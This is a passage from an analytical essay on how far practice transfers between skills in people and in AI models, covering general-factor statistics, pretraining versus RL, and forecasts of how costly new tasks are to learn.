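Still, 54 points is a large gap between two kinds of work in the same field. Both involve computer code, which these models have practised more than almost anything else, and OpenAI has a strong incentive to make its agents good at both. If agents learned new work as easily as they learn new games, one might expect a smaller gap.

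Difficulty could explain much of it. Noticing that a training run has gone wrong may often only require reading some graphs and logs. Serving code has to be correct and very fast on many machines at once, and a small mistake can slow everything down. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so they may give agents easy monitoring jobs and only the serving problems they couldn't quickly solve themselves.

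On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate without human help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The trend is hard to interpret because, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes, better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement, which a success rate may not capture.

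We could learn more about transfer from these figures if OpenAI also disclosed how much its agents had practised each kind of work. If they had trained on thousands of serving tasks and still succeeded only 25 percent of the time, the low score would reflect how hard the work is. If they had trained mostly on other kinds of programming, the score would measure how far those skills carry over, and a few weeks of practice might raise it considerably.

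## Do correlated benchmark scores show that skills transfer?

Language models have uneven abilities, but a model that leads in mathematics usually also ranks near the top in coding and science. This correlation does not by itself show that learning one of these skills improves the others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago, yet people show very little far transfer.

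### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, or *g*, which captures as much of the variation between people as a single number can. It usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in test scores.

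A common cause could make scores correlate without any transfer. Children who are healthy and go to good schools learn more maths and more history, even if neither subject helps with the other. Selection can strengthen the correlation, for example when schools give more demanding lessons in every subject to pupils who do well early.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate without any general ability behind them. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated elements and each test draws on a random half of them. Two tests will share about 25 of their 50 elements, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Thomson's model is close to Thorndike and Woodworth's theory, and it implies plenty of transfer if practice improves the shared elements. But practice may barely change some of those elements, such as how fast nerve cells send signals. People may also improve mainly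 by learning tricks that work on only one test.

Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed a third explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities support each other as a child develops. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, for instance, and following arguments teaches new words. In a simplified version of their model, each ability settles at

level = own component + *c* × (sum of all the other abilities' levels)

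If there are 16 abilities whose own components are unrelated, and *c* is only 0.05, any two abilities have a correlation of about 0.51. If training then raises one ability's own component by 10 points, it directly raises each of the others by half a point. Once all the abilities have finished affecting each other, the trained one is 11.4 points higher and each of the others is 1.9 points higher, a transfer ratio of about 0.17.

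So very weak transfer between any two abilities can produce a strong general factor, and that transfer would be hard to detect in training studies. Working-memory training improved scores on other memory tests by 0.24 standard deviations in studies with active controls. Even if that were a real increase in working memory, this version of the model would predict far transfer of only 0.01 to 0.04 standard deviations. Sala and colleagues found average far transfer of 0.03, so their results can't rule out mutualism.

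Practising intelligence tests doesn't seem to raise the general factor, *g*. *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) combined 64 studies in which nearly 27,000 people took the same tests more than once. People improved least on the tests that depend most on *g*, where they should have improved most if practice raised it. The method is crude, because it compares only the handful of tests in each battery, and retaking a test is very little practice. But the study of older Scots also suggested that years of schooling improve particular abilities rather than *g*.

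### The general factor in language models

Researchers have applied the same statistics to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, roughly comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac found one general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that a few components accounted for nearly all the variation in benchmark scores among about a hundred public models. Within a family of models, scores on these components rose steadily with the computing power used in training.

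Newer analyses mostly agree that one factor dominates. They include Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

| Study | Data | Variance explained by the largest factor |
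|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 models, 27 tasks | 33% (the next two explain 31% and 17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A large set of models' responses | Almost 70% |
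| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |

These percentages say little more than how strongly the tests correlate on average. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, then the largest component explains

share of variance = *r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*

With five completely unrelated tests, the share would still be 20 percent.

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are compared. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, because the newer ones are better at everything. Epoch AI gives this as a reason for caution about the median correlation of 0.73 it found between benchmarks. Krakauer tried to correct for it by subtracting the trend over time from each benchmark. The average correlation was then 0.71, and the largest component explained 77 percent of the variance instead of 90. A dominant factor therefore remains even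 among models of similar age.

Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. Among models released since September 2024, when the first ones trained to reason at length appeared, the general factor explained only 64 percent of the variance on four tests. But there were only four such models, and three components always explain all the variance among four models. Krakauer also points out that once the general factor is removed, the remaining correlations are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. However, an average of around −0.25 is expected when five tests have nearly equal weights in the general factor, because what is left of each model's scores then adds up to about zero. The remaining positive correlations, between competition maths and hard science questions and between school maths and writing short programs, are more informative.

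### More training in everything

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in either case.

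An invented example shows why. Suppose there is no transfer at all, and each unit of practice at a skill adds 10 points to that skill's score and nothing to any other. Four labs with different budgets then train models on all three skills, in slightly different proportions:

| Model | Coding | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 70 |

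The average correlation between the skills is 0.91, and a general factor explains 94 percent of the variance. Across these models, a model that scores 10 points higher in coding scores about 7 points higher in law on average. But if the second lab gives a copy of model B three more units of coding practice, its coding score rises from 30 to 60 while law stays at 20 and medicine at 30. The general factor in this table measures the size of the labs' budgets. Subtracting the trend over time wouldn't remove this factor, because some labs can afford more practice in every skill than others in the same month.

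To tell the two worlds apart, researchers need an experiment in which they decide what each model practises. They could make fifty copies of one model and give each a random amount of practice in each of coding, law and medicine. Copies with more coding practice would then be no more likely than the others to have had a lot of law practice. If they still scored higher on law, the coding practice must have caused the difference. Researchers could then compare the transfer ratio with the 7-for-10 relationship across models that labs trained in the usual way.

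The controlled runs with small models are a simple version of this experiment, and they suggest a large gap between correlation and transfer. Xi and colleagues' agents gained only about 0.08 points in other environments for every point they gained in the one where they trained, less than correlations of around 0.7 between benchmarks might lead one to expect. Those benchmarks cover different tasks from the agents' environments, though, and maths and coding scores gained more from training on other subjects.

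Epoch AI suggests a test that doesn't require training a model. Researchers could find a benchmark for a task so unusual that no lab would have trained for it, then check whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. Any success on such a task has to come from transfer, so a high correlation would be evidence for the deep world. But Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

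Epoch AI did find a hint, in its second component, that models' strengths depend partly on what labs choose to train. Models that score high on this component are good at agent tasks such as operating a computer, but worse at vision and advanced maths than their general level would suggest. The five highest were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this apparently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. The component is only borderline significant, and the models at the extremes date from 2024 and 2025. It is reasonable evidence that a lab's priorities affect what its models are good at, but weak evidence about how much skills transfer.

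### Does generality come from pretraining?

Pretraining is the most plausible common cause that is specific to language models. A model that has learned more than another from its pretraining text should do better on almost any test.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for something close to this view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki writes that the many methods developers use are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a model to predict data. He proposed that labs compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. Then

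log-perplexity = −(average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to this number. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

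OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that the models hadn't trained on. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If pretraining drives ability in general, one would expect mathematical breakthroughs to arrive together with much better prediction of code, as they did. But OpenAI also improved its other training during those years, so the timing alone can't establish that pretraining drives ability in general.

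The proposal fits the years before 2026 less well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later stages of training, above all from teaching models to reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but notes that it doesn't depend on RL at all. His comparison uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

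| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. They scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss, and both beat GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capability but not a maximum.

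Two labs' models are a small sample, but Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found much the same in 19 open models that reason before answering, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's index score from its release date and its log-perplexity before later training. Among models equally good at predicting text, the index score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) didn't require better text prediction. Measuring perplexity on web text instead of code made little difference, which partly answers the objection that OpenAI's figures might only show that its newer models had read more code.

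Generality therefore doesn't track pretraining alone. Pachocki's broader claim could still be right, because RL might mostly draw out abilities that pretraining supplied. Reasoning at length could draw out those abilities for many tasks at once. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, the minimum that pretraining sets is a poor guide to how capable a model can become.

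The timing of progress also suggests that RL brings broad gains. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time labs turned to RL and reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that this acceleration was specific to OpenAI, and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. He asks whether Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later. If so, progress sped up after the same change in training at two labs in different years, which makes coincidence less likely. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research.

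But even if RL caused both accelerations, they don't show that practice at one skill improved the rest. A lab that starts using RL on a large scale can train on maths, code, office work and web browsing at the same time, and an index of many benchmarks will rise whether or not training on one skill helps with the others. GPT-4o and o3 differ in everything OpenAI did after pretraining, so a better test would be to train a copy of GPT-4o to reason only on maths problems and see whether its scores in law and customer service rose too.

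## Is the human record a fair guide to trained agents?

The research on people can inform forecasts about AI only if people and models generalise in similar ways. One similarity is that in both, the benefit of practice shrinks as new tasks become less like the practised ones. *HITCH* (2026) gives a steep example from robotics. Its developers trained a Qwen model with 27 billion weights to operate a humanoid robot. They compared narrow training, on ten recorded runs of each task in the benchmark SIMPLE, with training on broader base tasks that came from neither of their two benchmarks:

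| Training | Success on SIMPLE | Success on HumanoidArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| SIMPLE runs | 95.0% | 18.8% |
| Base tasks | 51.1% | 42.5% |
| Base tasks and SIMPLE runs | 98.9% | 28.8% |

Narrow training raised the model's score by 91.7 points on the benchmark it had practised and by 2.5 points on the other benchmark, a transfer ratio of about 0.03. Adding the narrow runs to the base tasks lowered its score on HumanoidArena by about a third. In all of those runs, the robot picks up an object from a table in front of it. The model got better at carrying a box from a table to a shelf, but worse at navigation and opening a door. When it could reason before acting, it scored 38.8 percent, close to the 41.3 percent it reached with the base tasks alone. So it had probably picked up a habit of treating the other tasks like the ones with tables, rather than forgotten how to do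 them.

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, gave people and small neural networks the same task, which was to learn where six imaginary plants grow on a round planet in summer and in winter. A single rule linked the seasons, for example that the winter location is always 120 degrees clockwise from the summer one. Then six new plants appeared, and the rule either stayed the same or shifted by 30 or 180 degrees.

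Both people and networks did best with the new plants when the rule hadn't changed, and worst after the 180-degree shift. But similar rules were also easier to confuse. After the 30-degree shift, the networks and about half of the people wrongly applied the new rule when they returned to the old plants. After the 180-degree shift, the networks and most people kept the two rules apart. The people who mixed up the rules had been better at applying the first rule to new plants, while the others were better at remembering where individual plants grew.

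People and the networks show similar patterns, but the effects differ in size. On a scale where 0 is the opposite side of the planet and 1 is exactly right, the 180-degree shift lowered the accuracy of people's first answers by about 0.24 compared with an unchanged rule, and the networks' by 0.94. Guessing would score 0.5 on average, so the networks must have kept applying the old rule almost perfectly, while many people seem to have dropped it. The networks are also far simpler than a language model, and the experiment took people only 35 minutes. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning in brains and neural networks* found similar interference between partly similar tasks, which makes the parallel a little more convincing.

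All this fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) argue more specifically that, for people, transfer requires two tasks to share representations, such as the musical notes that both flute and piano players read. They say that using the same mental process, such as holding items in working memory, isn't enough.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and head of Safe Superintelligence, thinks that models generalise much worse than people. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he was puzzled that models do so well on hard tests but make basic mistakes at work. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. Sutskever suspects that labs design RL environments with the tests in mind, and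 that the resulting skills don't carry over well to other work.

Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem, memorises the proof techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, agree that the second will have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, but more extreme, because labs collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. When Patel asked what the second student had before those 100 hours, Sutskever said they had "it", a quality he remembered in a fellow undergraduate.

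The story is persuasive partly because it compares two different people. Someone who does very well after 100 hours is probably more talented, and we would expect a more talented person to have a better career anyway. The comparison between business consultants and restaurant managers has the same problem. To isolate the effect of the drilling, we would need two copies of the same student, one of whom stopped after 100 hours. The other copy's extra 9,900 hours might do little for their career, as the research on chess masters and abacus experts would suggest, but the story gives no reason to think the extra hours would harm it.

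Sutskever claims more broadly that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and much of his evidence is about how quickly people learn. A teenager can drive after about ten hours of practice, with no grader scoring each attempt. Sutskever thinks people have a robust internal sense of how well they are doing, while a model trained with the simplest form of RL learns nothing from an attempt until it has finished. But he also says this sense only makes learning faster, and that a model could learn the same things without it.

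Evolution might explain some of this, since our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever thinks that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive. But our distant ancestors didn't write software, and people still learn programming from comparatively little data. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, not just more built-in knowledge, though he declined to say what he thinks it is. That inference is a little hasty, because programming also draws on much older abilities, such as planning and following instructions.

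Sutskever's claim about how people learn is consistent with the finding that far transfer is rare. A teenager learns to drive in a few weeks whether or not they have played chess. People can be excellent learners even though practice at one thing hardly helps them with another. Sutskever says a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn on the job instead. A better learning method might make agents equally flexible without improving transfer between training environments.

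### A lock for people and models

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models more directly. The learner faces a door and seven levers, some of which do nothing. Three combinations open the door, each a pair of levers pushed in the right order, and the learner has 30 attempts to find all three. The learner then faces a second lock, where the levers are in new places but the combinations follow the same pattern, such as one lever followed by any one of three others.

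| Learner | Attempts with no earlier lock | Attempts after a similar lock | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | −10% |

Only the savings for people and Gemini are statistically significant. People also found their first combination sooner on the new lock, after 5 attempts instead of 9, which none of the models clearly did. Gemini improved only after finding its first combination, needing about one attempt to find the second instead of three. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models lack the abstract schemas that people use, and that this is a difference in kind.

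The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. People had opened earlier locks themselves, while the models only read a list of another lock's solutions, so some of the human improvement may come from practice with the levers. Gemini also had less room to improve, because without any help it found its first combination in 4.75 attempts, slightly fewer than people needed after practice.

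These models are also out of date. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 in about half as many actions as people needed. Unless practice on similar games explains that result, Sutskever's claim no longer holds for small, closed environments.

### Differences between training a person and training a model

A 25-year-old has been awake for roughly 146,000 hours, so a 20-hour course of memory exercises adds about 0.01 percent to their experience. Training gives a model nearly all of its abilities, and RL is no longer a small addition to pretraining. Sutskever believes, based on what people say on Twitter, that labs now use more computing power for RL than for pretraining. Such a short course has no measurable effect on an adult, but this is weak evidence about the effects of much larger amounts of training on a model.

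This objection is less damaging to the experiments on small models. Xi and colleagues gave a finished model a limited amount of extra practice, much as psychologists do with adults, and they also found little transfer. But the objection does make it riskier to extrapolate from experiments on either people or small models to a leading lab's full training.

People may also have fixed capacities that models lack. Thalmann and Schulz read the failure of cognitive training as strong evidence that practice can't improve basic mental processes. RL can adjust any of a model's weights, so a model may have no equivalent of a working memory that practice can't enlarge. OpenAI's o1 and o3 learned to reason at length and improved on many tests at once. Training seems to have improved a basic process in these models, although it may mostly have brought out abilities they already had.

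Labs can also train one model in far more fields than any person could study. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) notes that people have to learn everything in well under a million hours. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, trained on over 400 billion tokens, which would take more than 5,000 years to say aloud.

People can't copy what they have learned into someone else's brain. Griffiths notes that a learner's death would matter less if it could pass its data on to another copy. A lab can run attempts in thousands of environments in parallel and combine the lessons in one set of weights. The closest human equivalent is school, which covers perhaps a dozen subjects over twelve years. So we can't learn from human studies whether transfer improves after training in thousands of fields.

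Language models should have another advantage because nearly every task reaches them as text, whereas the market children in Kolkata had to switch from spoken bargaining to written sums. But models also struggle with unfamiliar formats, as the experiments with different harnesses showed. On the lock task, GPT-5.2 found all the combinations in 100 percent of runs on one type of lock and 67 percent on the other when it received text, but in 39 and 10 percent when it received only images. Gemini succeeded every time in either format, so this weakness depends on the model.

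The most important difference is probably how much data it takes to learn a new skill. In a later piece, Patel estimates that a person learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars, even counting a teenager's 16 years of experience of the physical world. The size of this gap is uncertain. Even a commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* who believes that brains learn from much less data agrees that the comparison is hard to make precisely.

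When transfer is weak, a person therefore needs less extra practice than a model. Suppose a new skill takes a person 100 hours to learn from scratch, and a model the equivalent of 100,000. If nothing either has already learned helps, the person spends a few weeks practicing, while the lab has to supply 100,000 hours of practice. But the lab has to train the model only once, because it can then copy it. If more than a thousand people would otherwise have had to learn the skill, the model needs less practice in total than they do. For a job that only fifty people do, such as running one company's unusual software, the lab may never consider the training worthwhile.

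### Is training more like evolution?

Much of this comparison depends on what in human life corresponds to training a model. Patel suggested to Sutskever that childhood and evolution might be counterparts to pretraining. Sutskever saw similarities with both but didn't think pretraining had a true human equivalent. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but somehow knows those things more deeply.

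Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a compromise in an early 2026 interview, Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential*. Language models start with random weights, while a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. Amodei therefore places pretraining and RL between evolution and an individual's learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, comparing a model's training data with a teenager's is misleading, because training must also provide some of what humans get from evolution.

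Researchers had already made similar arguments. Griffiths wrote that in people, evolution and learning each solve part of a problem that machines solve in one step. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes learning on several timescales, where slower learning makes faster learning more efficient. For example, evolution can favour animals that learn quickly during their lives, as Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated in a simulation.

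One objection to comparing pretraining with evolution is that the human genome is too small to store as much knowledge as a leading model's weights. Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while the weights take up terabytes. Patel therefore thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* likewise compares the genome to a program's code. In AI, people write most of that code, so training would correspond to a single lifetime.

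Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that brains are much of a guide. In remarks that Willison quotes, he says developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because models learn by imitating what people have put on the internet.

The genome's small size is a good argument against evolved knowledge, but a way of learning can take up very little space. Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers from random weights, and the models ended up using something close to ridge regression, whose formula fits on one line. In that narrow case, training produced a fast way of learning, much as evolution did. Amodei's comparison could therefore be right about what training can achieve, even if pretraining stores far more facts than a genome could.

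The choice of comparison affects which human evidence a forecaster should use:

| If training a model is most like | The most relevant human evidence is | It suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Practice by an adult | Studies of cognitive training and expertise | Little far transfer, so labs must train most skills separately |
| Childhood and school | Studies of schooling | Many skills, each useful for a modest range of tasks |
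| Evolution | People's inborn ability to learn | After enormous and varied training, new tasks may need few examples |

Amodei's position is between the last two rows, which would make the studies of cognitive training the least relevant. It also fits his expectation that broader RL will generalise as broader pretraining did. But evolution gives forecasters little to measure, because it produced human intelligence once, without a control group, and nobody knows which ancestral challenges made people good at learning.

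Evolution also selected for fast learning more directly than most RL does. An animal that took thousands of attempts to recognise a predator would have died. An RL agent earns its reward for completing the task, even if it needed thousands of earlier attempts to learn how. Training rewards fast learning only if the agent has to work something out during the attempt, as AdA did in DeepMind's games with hidden rules. Such environments are more like evolution than those where an agent repeatedly practises on the same web shop.

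### Which human findings carry over?

| Finding in people | Does it apply to models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gains shrink with distance from the practised task | Plausibly | Language-model agents, a robot controller and simple networks show the same pattern |
| Shared elements help, but partly similar tasks can interfere | Plausibly | People and networks behaved alike on the same task |
| Varied practice helps with new examples of a familiar task | Plausibly | Agents trained in varied harnesses did better in unseen ones |
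| Average far transfer from cognitive training is about zero | Not as a number | The doses were tiny, and people's basic capacities may be fixed |
| One person can master only a few fields | No | Labs can train one model in many fields at once and copy it |
| Comparing examples helps people notice when a principle applies | Untested for RL | Experiments have varied the tasks, not whether the agent compares them |
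| Understanding why a method works helps people adapt it | Untested for RL | Most graders reward the result, not the understanding |
| Years in one field save little time in learning a distant one | Untested at scale | Researchers would have to train a large model with and without the earlier field |

Some of the untested findings would be fairly cheap to study. Xiang and colleagues propose training that rewards models for transferring a method between problems that look different but have the same underlying structure. A researcher could give two copies of a small model the same pairs of practice problems and ask only one copy to write down what the problems in each pair have in common, as Gick and Holyoak's students did. Thalmann and Schulz recommend testing people and models on tasks from several fields that are new to both. This is possible with a small model whose training data is public,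 but much harder with a commercial model.

The last finding in the table matters most to forecasters because it concerns savings between distant fields. It is also the most expensive to test. Results from a single pair of fields, such as programming and accounting, wouldn't settle much, because that pair may have more in common than most.

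## Will new tasks keep getting cheaper to learn, or will transfer level off?

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer at the AI company Zyphra, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the improvement in recent models comes from data aimed at the skills their developers want. Qwen3 has nearly the same design as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, a difference Millidge attributes almost entirely to training data. He compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for an exam since birth, and Llama 2 to one who has wandered in from the jungle.

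Much of this data comes from experts, whom labs pay to write questions and show their reasoning. This reminded Millidge of the expert systems of earlier decades, for which specialists turned their reasoning into code. Millidge reasoned that if models need so much help, they still lack the core ability to learn that a general intelligence must have. Covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive. Millidge offered this as an impression from experience, without detailed evidence.

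The term "escape velocity" comes from a forum comment on the essay. The commenter found Millidge's view reasonable but described an opposite one, in which building environments for one missing skill after another might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models never learn as efficiently as people. Training on so many tasks might also reduce the number of examples needed to learn each new one, until a few were enough. The commenter didn't know which view was closer to the truth and wished somebody would measure whether models generalise further as their training gets more varied.

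### How fast would costs have to fall?

An invented model, which none of these forecasters uses, helps to separate the possibilities. Suppose every task would cost the same amount, *c*, to learn from scratch, and the *n*th task that a lab trains costs

cost of task *n* = *c* ÷ *n*^*a*

The exponent *a* measures how quickly earlier training makes new tasks cheaper. If it is zero, nothing transfers.

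| Case | Cost of the 100th task | Cost of the 10,000th task | Total for 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1.5 | 0.001*c* | 0.000001*c* | 2.6*c* |
| *a* = 1 | 0.01*c* | 0.0001*c* | 9.8*c* |
| *a* = 0.5 | 0.1*c* | 0.01*c* | 199*c* |
| Savings stuck at 90% | 0.1*c* | 0.1*c* | 1,000*c* |
| No transfer | *c* | *c* | 10,000*c* |

If *a* is above 1, the total stays below a fixed limit however many tasks the lab adds. For example, when *a* is 1.5, the total never passes 2.62*c*. If *a* is 1 or less, the total grows without limit, though more slowly than the number of tasks.

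Even if each new task takes fewer attempts to learn than the last, a model can need a great many tasks before a few examples are enough. Suppose *c* is 10,000 attempts and "a few" means ten, so the number needed has to fall by a factor of 1,000. That takes 100 tasks if *a* is 1.5, 1,000 tasks if it is 1, and a million if it is 0.5. A forecaster might reasonably treat the last case as a plateau, even though it is technically escape velocity.

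At the 100th task, an *a* of 0.5 also gives exactly the same cost as savings stuck at 90 percent. To tell them apart, a lab could train copies of a model on 100 and 1,000 tasks, teach both copies the same new task, and count the attempts each needs to reach a target score. Then

*a* = log(attempts after 100 tasks ÷ attempts after 1,000 tasks) ÷ log(1,000 ÷ 100)

If the first copy needs 1,000 attempts and the second needs 316, *a* is 0.5. If both need 1,000, savings have stopped growing. The published curves for adding environments show scores on new tasks without practice, so they don't provide these numbers. A new task that closely resembles the training tasks would also make *a* look too high, and a lab that leaves its hardest tasks until last could find that new tasks take more attempts even while transfer improves.

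Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements gives a reason to expect transfer to level off. Some of what an agent learns from a task is useful almost everywhere, such as checking its work, and the rest is specific, such as the rules for a tax return. Once the agent has learned the general part, it still has to learn the specific part of each new task. The training a new task needs will then keep falling only if specific parts recur from earlier tasks, or if the agent gets better at learning them.

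### Will RL repeat the history of pretraining?

Optimists expect agents to get better at learning the specifics of new tasks because language models already did. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do many new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, often better than models trained specially for them. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predicted in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that RL would soon make a similar advance. They expected labs to move from a few environments to thousands of varied ones, and agents to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. Their company, Mechanize, builds RL environments, so it would profit if they are right.

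They also estimated how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Using as much computing power for RL as leading labs use for pretraining would require about a thousand times as much practice, or 6,000 years, which they round up to 10,000.

The figure of 10,000 years is the amount of practice that would use up a certain budget. It isn't based on any evidence about where generalisation begins, which could take far less practice or far more.

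To get so many tasks, Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training", in which a model rebuilds an existing program from a detailed specification. Grading is easy because the copy either behaves like the original or doesn't, and there is plenty of software on the internet to copy. But these tasks would all be programming, and in Goddard and colleagues' experiments, small models trained on a narrow range of tasks failed outside that range, no matter how many tasks they had practised. Barnett and colleagues also doubt that replication training would lead to full automation, since good programmers aren't necessarily good managers.

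Dario Amodei made a similar argument from experience in the early 2026 interview with Patel. GPT-1, trained mostly on fiction, didn't generalise well to other kinds of text, but GPT-2, trained on a wide range of web pages, did. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it. RL has also broadened, from competition maths to programming and then to many other tasks, and Amodei expects it to generalise in the same way. He says Anthropic builds environments so that its models generalise, without trying to cover every skill.

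The experiments with tiny models give the analogy some support, because those models switched from memorising to a general method as the number of tasks grew. But web text was free and already covered most subjects, whereas somebody has to build each RL task, and the available tasks are heavily skewed towards work that a computer can grade. An RL agent also gets less feedback than a model in pretraining, which gets it on every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that an agent may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded.

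In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab (2026) say they think today's models are poor at solving new problems by combining familiar skills, so each new field will need its own training data. They propose a harness that breaks a problem into steps, each similar to something the model has been trained on. Two long tasks with the same structure then look alike to the model, even if their subjects differ. This could reduce the training needed for new tasks without changing how well the model itself generalises, but only for work that a person or the model can divide this way.

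It also matters whether skill at short tasks carries over to long ones. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, the forecaster expects models to develop "agency skills", the planning and adaptation needed to progress from hour-long tasks to year-long ones. Patel doubts this in a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He cites a remark by Amodei that a model trained on short stretches of text may do worse with long ones. This is weak evidence, as Patel partly admits, because the remark was about how much text a model can handle, and a year-long project requires much more than that.

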